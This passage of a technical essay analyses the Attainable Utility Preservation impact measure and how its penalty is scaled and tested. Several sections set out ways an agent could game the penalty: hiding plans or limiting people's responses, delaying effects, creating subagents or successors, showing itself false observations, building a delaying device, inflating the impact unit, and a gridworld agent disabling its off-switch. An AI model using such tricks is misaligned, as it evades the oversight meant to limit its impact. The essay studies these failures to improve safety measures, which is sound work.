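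The agent can't reduce a penalty after the fact, but it can offset in advance by acting early to prevent a later one. Suppose a plan would provoke a large reaction from people that would add 0.08 to the penalty. If some preparation with a penalty of 0.01 would prevent that reaction, the agent lowers its total penalty by 0.07 by preparing. It might hide the plan from people or limit what they can do about it, and Turner lists both.

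The agent could also delay an effect until after the epoch, when the long-term penalties no longer count it. The effect might still incur the immediate penalty, which covers the full attainable-utility horizon after each act. If the horizon is 100 years, the agent would have to delay the effects of an act in year 60 until after year 160 to avoid that penalty.

Armstrong's main objection, in a reply posted on 25 September 2018, was that wireheading can defeat the penalty even with the full auxiliary set of computable utility functions, because those functions are defined over the agent's actions and observations rather than directly over the world. He compares a first action that has no effect with one that creates a subagent to pursue the main goal with almost no limits, while leaving the agent's later observations exactly as likely as they would have been.

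Only labels distinguish the two moves in the auxiliary goals. For every goal that shows a change when the agent creates the subagent, another shows the same change when the agent makes the empty move. The second goal is the same program with the two labels swapped, so it has almost the same length and therefore almost the same weight. When the agent adds up the changes across all the goals, the most disruptive move available gets about the same penalty as doing nothing.

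Armstrong suggested using auxiliary goals that track important features of the world. He pointed out that this would make AUP nearly the same as one of his earlier proposals, which defines low impact by a very long list of variables for the agent to leave alone. Turner had hoped to avoid writing such a list.

Another commenter described a helper that doesn't rely on false observations. In this example, the agent cares about goal R, but the penalty depends only on how well the agent can achieve goals A and B. The agent can already achieve A at will and can do nothing about B. It builds a powerful machine that maximizes R but will switch to A whenever the agent asks. The machine adds little to the penalty because A is still fully attainable and B is still out of reach.

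In another example from the comments, an agent has found a way to seize control in 100 steps, and control is so useful that the agent would seek it first whatever its goal. Each step of the plan would normally incur a small penalty, because it brings control one step closer than idling would. To avoid this, the agent first builds a device that will delay it by one step if it never idles during the next 100. It then takes control after 101 steps whether it idles once or is delayed by the device. Acting and idling now look equally good for every goal, so the penalty for each step is zero.

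For example, suppose making a paperclip takes the agent one time step. Each step towards control then counts as about one unit. The plan would count as 100 units without the device, ten times an allowance of ten, and as zero with it.

The example works against the immediate penalty. By the definitions in the post, the long-term penalty should still catch most of the plan. To calculate it, the agent imagines waiting before it pursues any goal, and the waiting includes idle steps, so the device would never cause a delay. One more completed step would then put control one step closer, as it would without the device. (The commenter doesn't discuss this.)

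### Requiring every act to serve the goal

Turner noticed that these tricks all include actions that don't advance the agent's main goal. A robot that delivers boxes has no use for a machine that shows it false observations, except to lower its penalty. He proposes forbidding such actions, a defence he calls intent verification.

In the strict version, the agent calculates how well it could achieve its main goal by the end of the epoch after each act. An act receives the 1.01 penalty unless the result is strictly better than after doing nothing. Suppose the delivery robot's attainable utility for its main goal is 0.80 if it waits a moment, 0.82 if it starts walking to the shelf, and 0.79 if it starts building the false display. Only walking is allowed. The delaying device fails the same test because it can only delay the plan.

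The strict version depends on dividing behaviour finely enough to expose the useless steps. If the agent could create Armstrong's subagent in a single act, that act would pass because it serves the main goal very well. For agents with such large actions, Turner suggests allowing only acts that an unrestrained maximizer of the main goal would choose, or acts close to those. The agent would follow that maximizer's plan until the penalty for the next act was too high. Turner argues that creating the subagent would fail this test, because an unrestrained maximizer wouldn't waste resources on concealment.

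Armstrong doubted that the check could separate honest restraint from evasion. A robot making coffee has to avoid crushing a baby on the way, and the detour may delay the coffee. He argued that if plans are divided into small enough steps, every plan except the unrestrained best one contains steps that set the main goal back, so the check would reject careful plans along with deceptive ones. Turner answered that a careful step only has to be better than doing nothing, so making one paperclip passes even though making a million would score higher.

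A detour around a vase shows where this answer runs out. Suppose the robot is facing the shelf, with the vase directly in its path. To go around, it first has to turn left. After the turn it is facing the wrong way, and it would have been closer to delivering the box if it had stood still for that second. The strict check therefore forbids the turn. The robot can't walk straight ahead either, because breaking the vase has too large a penalty, so it does nothing. With "walk around the vase" as a single action, it would pass. (The example is not Armstrong's, but it follows his argument.)

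Turner called it an open question how many gentle plans would pass the check, and he said he would rather the check be too strict than too lax.

In the same discussion, a commenter asked whether the check would make an agent in a fully predictable world wait until the last moment. If a job takes 5 steps and the epoch has 100, doing nothing at step 1 leaves the job as attainable as starting it. Starting early is therefore not a strict improvement, so the check forbids starting until any further delay would miss the deadline. Turner agreed that this would happen in such worlds but expected them to be uncommon. He also lists as a flaw that the long-term penalty captures less as the epoch runs out, so the check would push the work into the period when the agent measures its impact least well.

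Daniel Filan, another AI safety researcher, worried about plans that pass the check. Turner had given the example of an agent working as a chauffeur. Driving by hand is difficult for an AUP agent because at every moment it compares its next movement with letting go of the wheel. It might instead build a self-driving car and start it with a single act, which Turner thought the looser form of the check would permit. Filan inferred that AUP agents might generally work by building a successor to carry out the whole plan and then doing nothing themselves. He noted that people couldn't interrupt the successor as easily as the original agent. Turner thinks building a high-impact successor counts as much as being one, so the penalty would limit what the successor did, but this wouldn't make the successor easier to stop.

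Filan also argued that the penalty allows an AUP agent to warn people about a natural disaster only if it allows the agent to cause one, since it ignores the direction of a change. He thought intent verification would not help if causing a disaster turned out to be an unforeseen way of scoring highly on the main goal. Turner replied that an agent meant to protect people would gain nothing by causing disasters and would risk being caught and shut down. Filan answered that impact measures exist for exactly the cases where a goal rewards something crazy that nobody foresaw. His answer is hard to rebut, because intent verification tests whether an act serves the stated goal, so it would approve a disaster that served that goal.

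### Why a different unit would not help

The tricks for hiding impact don't depend on the paperclip, so choosing a better reference action doesn't stop them. Suppose an honest job has a penalty of 0.004, and a disguised act that should have a penalty of 0.8 gets only 0.002. Any limit that allows the honest job then also allows the disguised act.

| Impact unit | Budget at N = 10 | Scaled penalty, honest job | Scaled penalty, disguised act |
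|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.0002 | 0.002 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.0001 | 0.001 | 4 | 2 |

A smaller unit raises both penalties by the same factor, so the disguised act's penalty is always half the job's. Any unit small enough to rule out the disguised act therefore also rules out the job. If the recorded penalty is zero, the scaled penalty is zero for every unit.

Dividing by the reference action does give some protection against a trick that hides everything. If a false display keeps all the auxiliary goals equally attainable whatever the agent does, then sending the paperclip signal also appears to have no impact. The unit falls to zero, and the agent has to stop. To profit from the trick, it would have to hide its own large acts and leave the paperclip's small effect visible. (This follows from Turner's rules, though he doesn't mention it.)

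If the formula misses some damage, the agent has no reason to repair it later. The agent compares each act with doing nothing from its present situation, which now includes the damage. Repairing it would change the agent's attainable utilities, so the repair would be penalized. Filan objected that AUP's baseline preserves departures from normality, whereas comparing the world with how it would have been if the agent had never acted would tend to correct them.

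Turner thought that an agent whose model had just failed should do nothing and let people clean up, since any repair it attempted would rely on the same faulty model. Filan agreed for cases where people are already moving to shut the agent down. But he pointed out that they may take a while to notice, and that some errors come from bad luck rather than a bad model.

### Agents that maximize the formula and systems trained with it

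Most of these tricks require an agent that searches possible plans for the one that scores highest under the formula. Turner, writing as TurnTrout, made the same assumption when he later reviewed his own post. He restated the idea as an agent that maximizes a utility function while penalizing itself for becoming more able to maximize it.

He has since questioned how well that picture fits the way people build AI. He added a note to the top of the copy of *Towards a New Impact Measure* on his own website, though the forum version has no such note. He writes that the post treats reward functions as specifying goals, and he calls this a misconception that can seriously damage one's understanding of how AI works. In many cases, he writes, a reward is more like a learning rate for a single piece of data. Each experience during training changes the system slightly, and the reward affects how large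 that change is. The finished system has habits from training, but it need not contain the reward formula or try to score highly by it.

If so, adding a scaled penalty to the reward doesn't make the agent seek a low scaled penalty. A trained robot would have no particular reason to avoid a battery gauge or to swap the commands for the furnace and the paperclip device. The delaying device seems especially unlikely, since the robot would have to understand the formula and build something solely to exploit it.

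Training could still reinforce simpler tricks. Suppose that in one practice run out of a thousand, the robot happens to let its battery run down before a disruptive job. This makes the unit larger, so the penalty is smaller and the run gets a higher reward. Training then makes that sequence more likely, and after enough repetitions the robot may do it regularly without representing the unit. A running minimum would help, because letting the battery run down would no longer raise the reward.

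Some of the problems don't depend on what the system is trying to do. A mistaken belief about shutdown lowers the running minimum by the same amount in any system that keeps one. The rule against raising the unit penalizes ordinary spending whether or not the robot is trying to get a larger budget. And the formula can miss an effect because none of the auxiliary goals happens to depend on it.

The note also matters less for systems that use the formula while they run, as the gridworld agents that planned ahead did. A designer could do the same with a trained model by having it propose plans and having a separate program pick the one with the best score after penalties. That program maximizes the formula regardless of what the model has learned to pursue, so if a proposed plan inflates the unit or hides its impact, the program will tend to pick it.

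## Other ways to fix the allowance

A designer who uses a reference action has to store a running minimum, decide what happens when the unit reaches zero, and keep the agent from tampering with the device. She can avoid most of this work by dividing the penalty by something else. In the 2019 version of AUP, Turner and colleagues allow two denominators: the penalty of some mild action, or the agent's total attainable utility across the auxiliary set after doing nothing. Turner still offered both in his 2022 dissertation.

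### The same act on two scales

Suppose an agent has three auxiliary goals. After doing nothing, its attainable utilities are 10, 20 and 30, which add up to 60. After a certain act they are 9, 20 and 33, so the act has a penalty of 1 + 0 + 3 = 4. The reference action has a penalty of 0.3. (All the figures are invented.)

If the designer divides by the total, the act scores 4/60, or about 0.067. If she divides by the reference action's penalty, it scores 4/0.3, or about 13.3 units.

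In this situation, both scales give her the same result. The total is 200 times the reference action's penalty, so a λ of 2/3 with the total has the same effect as an allowance of 300 units. Either way, the agent loses 0.044 of reward for the act. The choice of scale matters only when the rewards or the agent's circumstances change.

A designer could accidentally add 100 to every attainable utility by giving every auxiliary goal a small bonus at each step. With γ at 0.996, the default in the gridworld experiments, a bonus of 0.4 per step is worth 0.4/(1 − 0.996) = 100 over the agent's whole future.

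| Auxiliary rewards | Total | Penalty of the act | Penalty / total | In units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| as first written | 60 | 4 | 0.067 | 13.3 |
| all multiplied by 10 | 600 | 40 | 0.067 | 13.3 |
| with the bonus added | 360 | 4 | 0.011 | 13.3 |

With the bonus, the first score falls to a sixth of what it was, while the count of units stays the same. If λ is still 2/3, the agent will accept six times as much impact for the same reward, even though only the way the designer wrote down the goals has changed.

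This follows from Turner and colleagues' Proposition 1, on rescaling. If the designer replaces each auxiliary reward R with cR + b, using the same positive c and the same b for every goal, each attainable utility Q becomes cQ + b/(1 − γ). The added term drops out of every penalty, and c cancels when she divides one penalty by another.

The total still includes the bonus because nothing is subtracted. In the example, the total becomes 60c + 3b/(1 − γ), and the score is safe from rewriting only if b is zero.

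Turner and colleagues also allow dividing by the total only when every auxiliary reward is positive. Attainable utilities of 10, 20 and −40 would add up to −10, and dividing by −10 would turn the penalty into a bonus for having an impact. Naiff and Goel use absolute values in the denominator, which would make it 70 here. This prevents a negative denominator, but the score would still depend on b.

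### Two cases that Proposition 1 leaves out

In the proof, the agent receives the bonus in every state, even after a shutdown. A real program may well stop giving rewards once the agent is off, in which case the bonus rewards the agent for staying on. A shutdown would then take the three attainable utilities from 360 to 0, compared with 60 to 0 without the bonus.

With the total as the denominator, the shutdown scores exactly 1 both times. In units it scores 200 the first time and 1,200 the second, because making a paperclip doesn't affect whether the agent stays on and the unit is still 0.3. So the total is the steadier scale for losing everything, while the reference action is the steadier one for acts that leave the agent running. (Turner and colleagues don't discuss this case.)

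The other case is a change to a single goal, which neither denominator corrects for. If only the third goal's rewards are ten times larger, the act's penalty becomes 31 and the total becomes 330, so the first score rises from 0.067 to 0.094. The count of units can change too, as the ratio between the spill and the box did in the paint example.

In 2020 Turner described a version whose result stays the same if the designer multiplies any one goal's rewards by ten. He divides each goal's change by that goal's own attainable utility and averages the results, which here gives (1/10 + 0/20 + 3/30)/3, or about 0.067. The designer could instead divide each goal's change by the reference action's effect on that goal. But if the reference action, making a paperclip, had no effect on one of the goals, she would be dividing by zero.

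### What the reference action costs in return

The total uses only the attainable utilities after doing nothing, which the agent needs for every penalty anyway. The unit also requires the attainable utilities after the reference action, so an agent with 30 auxiliary goals has to make 30 more estimates at every step. These may take little computation if the agent has already learned a value for each of its actions, but they take a lot if it has to plan ahead separately for each goal.

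Errors are a bigger problem than the extra work, because the unit is a small difference between large numbers. Suppose the true attainable utilities after the reference action are 9.9, 19.9 and 29.9, and the agent underestimates the last one by 1%, at 29.6. The unit doubles from 0.3 to 0.6, so the act counts as 6.7 units instead of 13.3. If the denominator were the total instead, an error of the same size would change it by only half a percent.

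Random errors don't average out, either. The formula takes absolute values, so when an act's true effect is close to zero, an error in either direction makes its penalty larger. Small penalties therefore grow proportionally more than big ones. On average this makes the unit too large and the budget too generous. This argument is not in the paper. Turner and colleagues do prove that an agent learning its attainable utilities will settle on the right scaled penalty with either denominator, but their proof requires more accurate estimates the smaller the denominator can get.

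The agent can also deliberately inflate the unit, for example by swapping its commands around. If the auxiliary rewards are all positive and nobody will edit them, the total is simpler and harder to disrupt, but an agent can increase it by becoming more powerful.

### When the agent gains power

An agent that gains resources can achieve most goals better. This raises its total attainable utility, so the same change in attainable utility scores lower than before. By 2020 Turner considered this a defect. He had also made the agent's own goal the only auxiliary goal by then, to close some of the loopholes created by measuring other goals. The denominator was therefore how well the agent could achieve its own goal after doing nothing.

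He thought that going from 0.9 to 0.99 takes far more power than going from 0.5 to 0.9, because each further gain needs more resources than the last. An agent might get from 0.5 to 0.9 just by being more useful to its designers and taking basic security precautions, but getting from 0.9 to 0.99 would probably involve taking power away from people.

Dividing by attainable utility ranks these two steps the wrong way round. The first scores 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, and the second scores 0.09/0.9 = 0.1.

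A reference action can get the order right. The earlier battery example, in which charge for *c* paperclips gives an attainable utility of c/(c + 10), has the kind of diminishing returns Turner describes. The agent has to increase its charge from 10 paperclips' worth to 90 to raise that utility from 0.5 to 0.9, and from 90 to 990 to raise it from 0.9 to 0.99.

| Step | Divided by attainable utility | Impact unit before the step | In units |
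|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.0263 | 15 |
| 0.9 to 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.0010 | 89 |

The unit shrinks as the battery fills, so the second step counts as about six times the first. This works only for the kind of power that makes paperclips cheaper to the agent. If the agent gained influence over people instead of energy, the unit might hardly change. (Turner doesn't make this comparison.)

Turner's own remedy was to divide by the disadvantage of inaction. This is how much worse the agent can do at its own goal if it spends one step doing nothing than if it acts as well as possible straight away. The penalty becomes

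λ × (gain in attainable utility compared with doing nothing) / (disadvantage of inaction)

and it is zero if the act brings no gain. Suppose the best available action would leave the agent's attainable utility at 0.901, while doing nothing would leave it at 0.900, and neither brings any immediate reward. With the old denominator, the best action scores 0.001/0.9, or about 0.001. With the new one, it scores 0.001/0.001 = 1, and an action that achieves half the gain scores 0.5. If the disadvantage is zero because doing nothing is already the best choice, the agent does nothing, much as it does when a paperclip unit reaches zero.

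The new denominator also compares each act with another act, but the other act is now the most effective one available instead of a trivial one. The penalty no longer fades as the agent grows stronger. But it no longer measures size across situations, either. Both steps in the table would score 1 if each were the best action available at the time, and so would the best first step towards making a single paperclip. The cost of a plan then depends mostly on how many of its steps are close to optimal, so a designer couldn't use this scale to allow ten paperclips' worth of impact. (That conclusion follows from the formula, but Turner doesn't draw it.)

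Turner tested the new formula in the gridworld with the off-switch. The agent that looks only one step ahead now disabled the switch only when λ was 0.125 or lower, whereas with the old formula it had done so at any λ up to 1. It also no longer incurred a penalty for finishing the level, which had been the main obstacle to a larger λ. It isn't clear how much of this improvement comes from the denominator, because Turner had also changed the auxiliary goal, stopped counting immediate reward and stopped penalizing losses. He left open whether the formula would produce mild behavior in richer environments. Stuart Armstrong pointed out to him that an agent could still avoid the penalty by making acting and idling equally good.

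### Using no denominator at all

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) extends AUP from gridworlds to larger environments and drops the denominator. The penalty is just λ times the average change across the auxiliary goals.

They tested this in SafeLife, a set of games based on Conway's Game of Life, in which grid cells live or die depending on their neighbors. The agent earns reward for creating or removing certain patterns. A separate score, which the agent never sees, measures how much it disturbs the existing green patterns. Most runs had only one auxiliary goal. A neural network learned to compress each image of the game into a single number, and the goal was to make that number as large as possible.

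During training, λ rose steadily from 0.001 to 0.1, so the penalty started lenient and became stricter. The paper's reason is that an agent facing a large λ too early will avoid the penalty by doing nothing and never adapt. Turner's advice for choosing N is the opposite, to start strict and then loosen. Starting leniently is acceptable in a game, where a ruined pattern does no harm, but the paper warns that an AUP agent can still make serious mistakes while it trains.

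The researchers also tried larger final values of λ on one of the tasks:

| Final λ | Side-effect score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| no penalty | 4.25 | 31.4 |
| 0.1 | 2.19 | 30.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 12.1 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.0 |

At 0.1, the agent kept 98% of the reward with about half the side effects. At 5, it stopped moving.

A designer can choose a sensible setting from this table, but she can't reuse it in another project. If the network's output were twice as large, every change would be twice as large too, and a λ of 0.1 would act like 0.2. The paper lists a λ of 0.001 for a variant that replaced the network with a random projection of the image. It doesn't explain why this value is a hundred times smaller, but it seems likely that the two auxiliary rewards differ in scale.

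The number of auxiliary goals also affected the reward, even though the formula averages over them. With λ at 0.1, the reward fell from 30.9 with one goal to 9.6 with four and 0.2 with eight. This surprised the researchers, because adding goals had helped in the gridworlds.

The settings were tuned on one task and then used on three others, where the AUP agent caused 39%, 63% and about 75% of the side effects caused by an agent with no penalty. The tasks differ in many ways, so scale may not be the cause, but the same λ clearly didn't produce the same amount of caution each time. Leaving out the denominator suits a designer who can try several values of λ in a simulation of the actual job. If the first trial has to take place in the real world, it gives her no basis for choosing one.

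### Lowering the weight until something happens

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, faced the same problem before AUP existed. Their AI maximizes

U = u − μR

where *u* is its ordinary goal, R is a penalty for impact and μ is the penalty's weight. They measure R by comparing the world with one in which nobody ever managed to switch the AI on. They put an upper limit on *u* but not on R, so that the AI can't justify a huge impact with a huge gain.

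To set μ, they consider starting with a value so large that the AI does nothing, then gradually reducing it until the AI takes an action that increases *u*. This is the same search as raising N from 1, since μ corresponds to 1/(N × ImpactUnit).

Armstrong and Levinstein didn't think gradually reducing μ was especially safe, because nobody knows how fast to reduce it. A team might spend a million steps in the range where the AI does nothing, and the next step might take μ past the safe range and into the dangerous one.

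Using the impact of a small reference action as the unit helps a little with this, because each increase in N changes the weight by a smaller fraction than the last and represents an amount of disruption that people can picture.

The unit doesn't help with their main objection, which is that there may be no safe range. If people can tell that the AI has done something, they may report and comment on it, and the news could influence economic policy or the future development of AI. An AI that can predict these effects has to count them as impact. Its only options might then be doing nothing or having a large impact, whatever the value of μ.

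Armstrong and Levinstein therefore looked for ways to permit particular effects instead of an amount of impact. The simplest is to exempt only the AI's message to its operators from the penalty. They call this an "unsafe output channel" because nothing makes the message safe.

A narrower exemption works for stock tips. The AI recommends one stock out of a thousand, and if it is off, a random device recommends one instead. The penalty compares the worlds with the AI on and off, but only those in which people later announce that the recommended stock beat all the others. The AI can therefore make that announcement much more likely without penalty, but the world must otherwise look like one in which a random guess happened to be right.

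"Low Impact Artificial Intelligences" suggests a way to handle an asteroid heading for Earth, the case in which Rohin Shah thought an AUP agent would be useless. Two AIs each work out one coordinate for aiming a laser. Each is designed to consider only worlds in which the other is off. In those worlds the laser misses whatever coordinate the AI gives, so giving the right one has almost no impact. Both AIs are actually on, so the laser hits. The scheme fails if the AIs can see each other, because each would then have to act on an assumption it knows to be false.

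Exemptions like these make sense when the designer can describe in advance the effect she wants. A robot that does odd jobs around a house will have effects nobody can list, but an allowance in units at least applies to all of them.

### Adjusting the coefficient from experience

Overman and Bayati drop the denominator and keep adjusting the coefficient in response to observed losses, so that the rate of losses approaches a target the designer chose.

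For minor, frequent harms, this kind of feedback has a clear advantage over a reference action. Someone who runs a thousand delivery robots can adjust the coefficient until scratches to furniture are rare enough, without working out how many units a scratch is worth. If the auxiliary rewards are ten times too large, the coefficient will end up ten times smaller.

For this to work, she has to be able to observe the harm. If a robot damages a pipe inside a wall and the leak takes ten years to show, she will record the job as a success, and the coefficient will go down when it should have gone up. Somebody also has to decide which outcomes count as losses, which takes some of the knowledge of human values that Turner hoped an impact measure wouldn't need.

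The second requirement is that people survive the harm and can still correct the setting. With a target of 1%, a thousand jobs will cause about ten losses. Ten scratched tables may be acceptable as a way to learn the right coefficient, but ten collapsed houses are not.

Choosing a stricter target doesn't remove the problem, because the designer only finds out that the coefficient was too low after a loss. If she lowers it after every period without harm, it will keep falling until something goes wrong, but if she never lowers it, an agent that starts out too cautious will stay that way. The record also contains no evidence of kinds of disaster that haven't happened yet.

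A reference action requires no record of past harm. The agent predicts each penalty before it acts, so the designer can set N at 1 before the agent has done anything. But she has to trust those predictions and her own sense of how much disruption a paperclip represents.

She could also use both. Suppose she decides that ten units is the most she would ever allow. After a few scratches, feedback might cut the allowance to four, and after a quiet month it might let the allowance climb back to ten. However long the quiet lasted, it would not go to eleven unless she decided to raise the limit herself. (None of these authors proposes this combination.)
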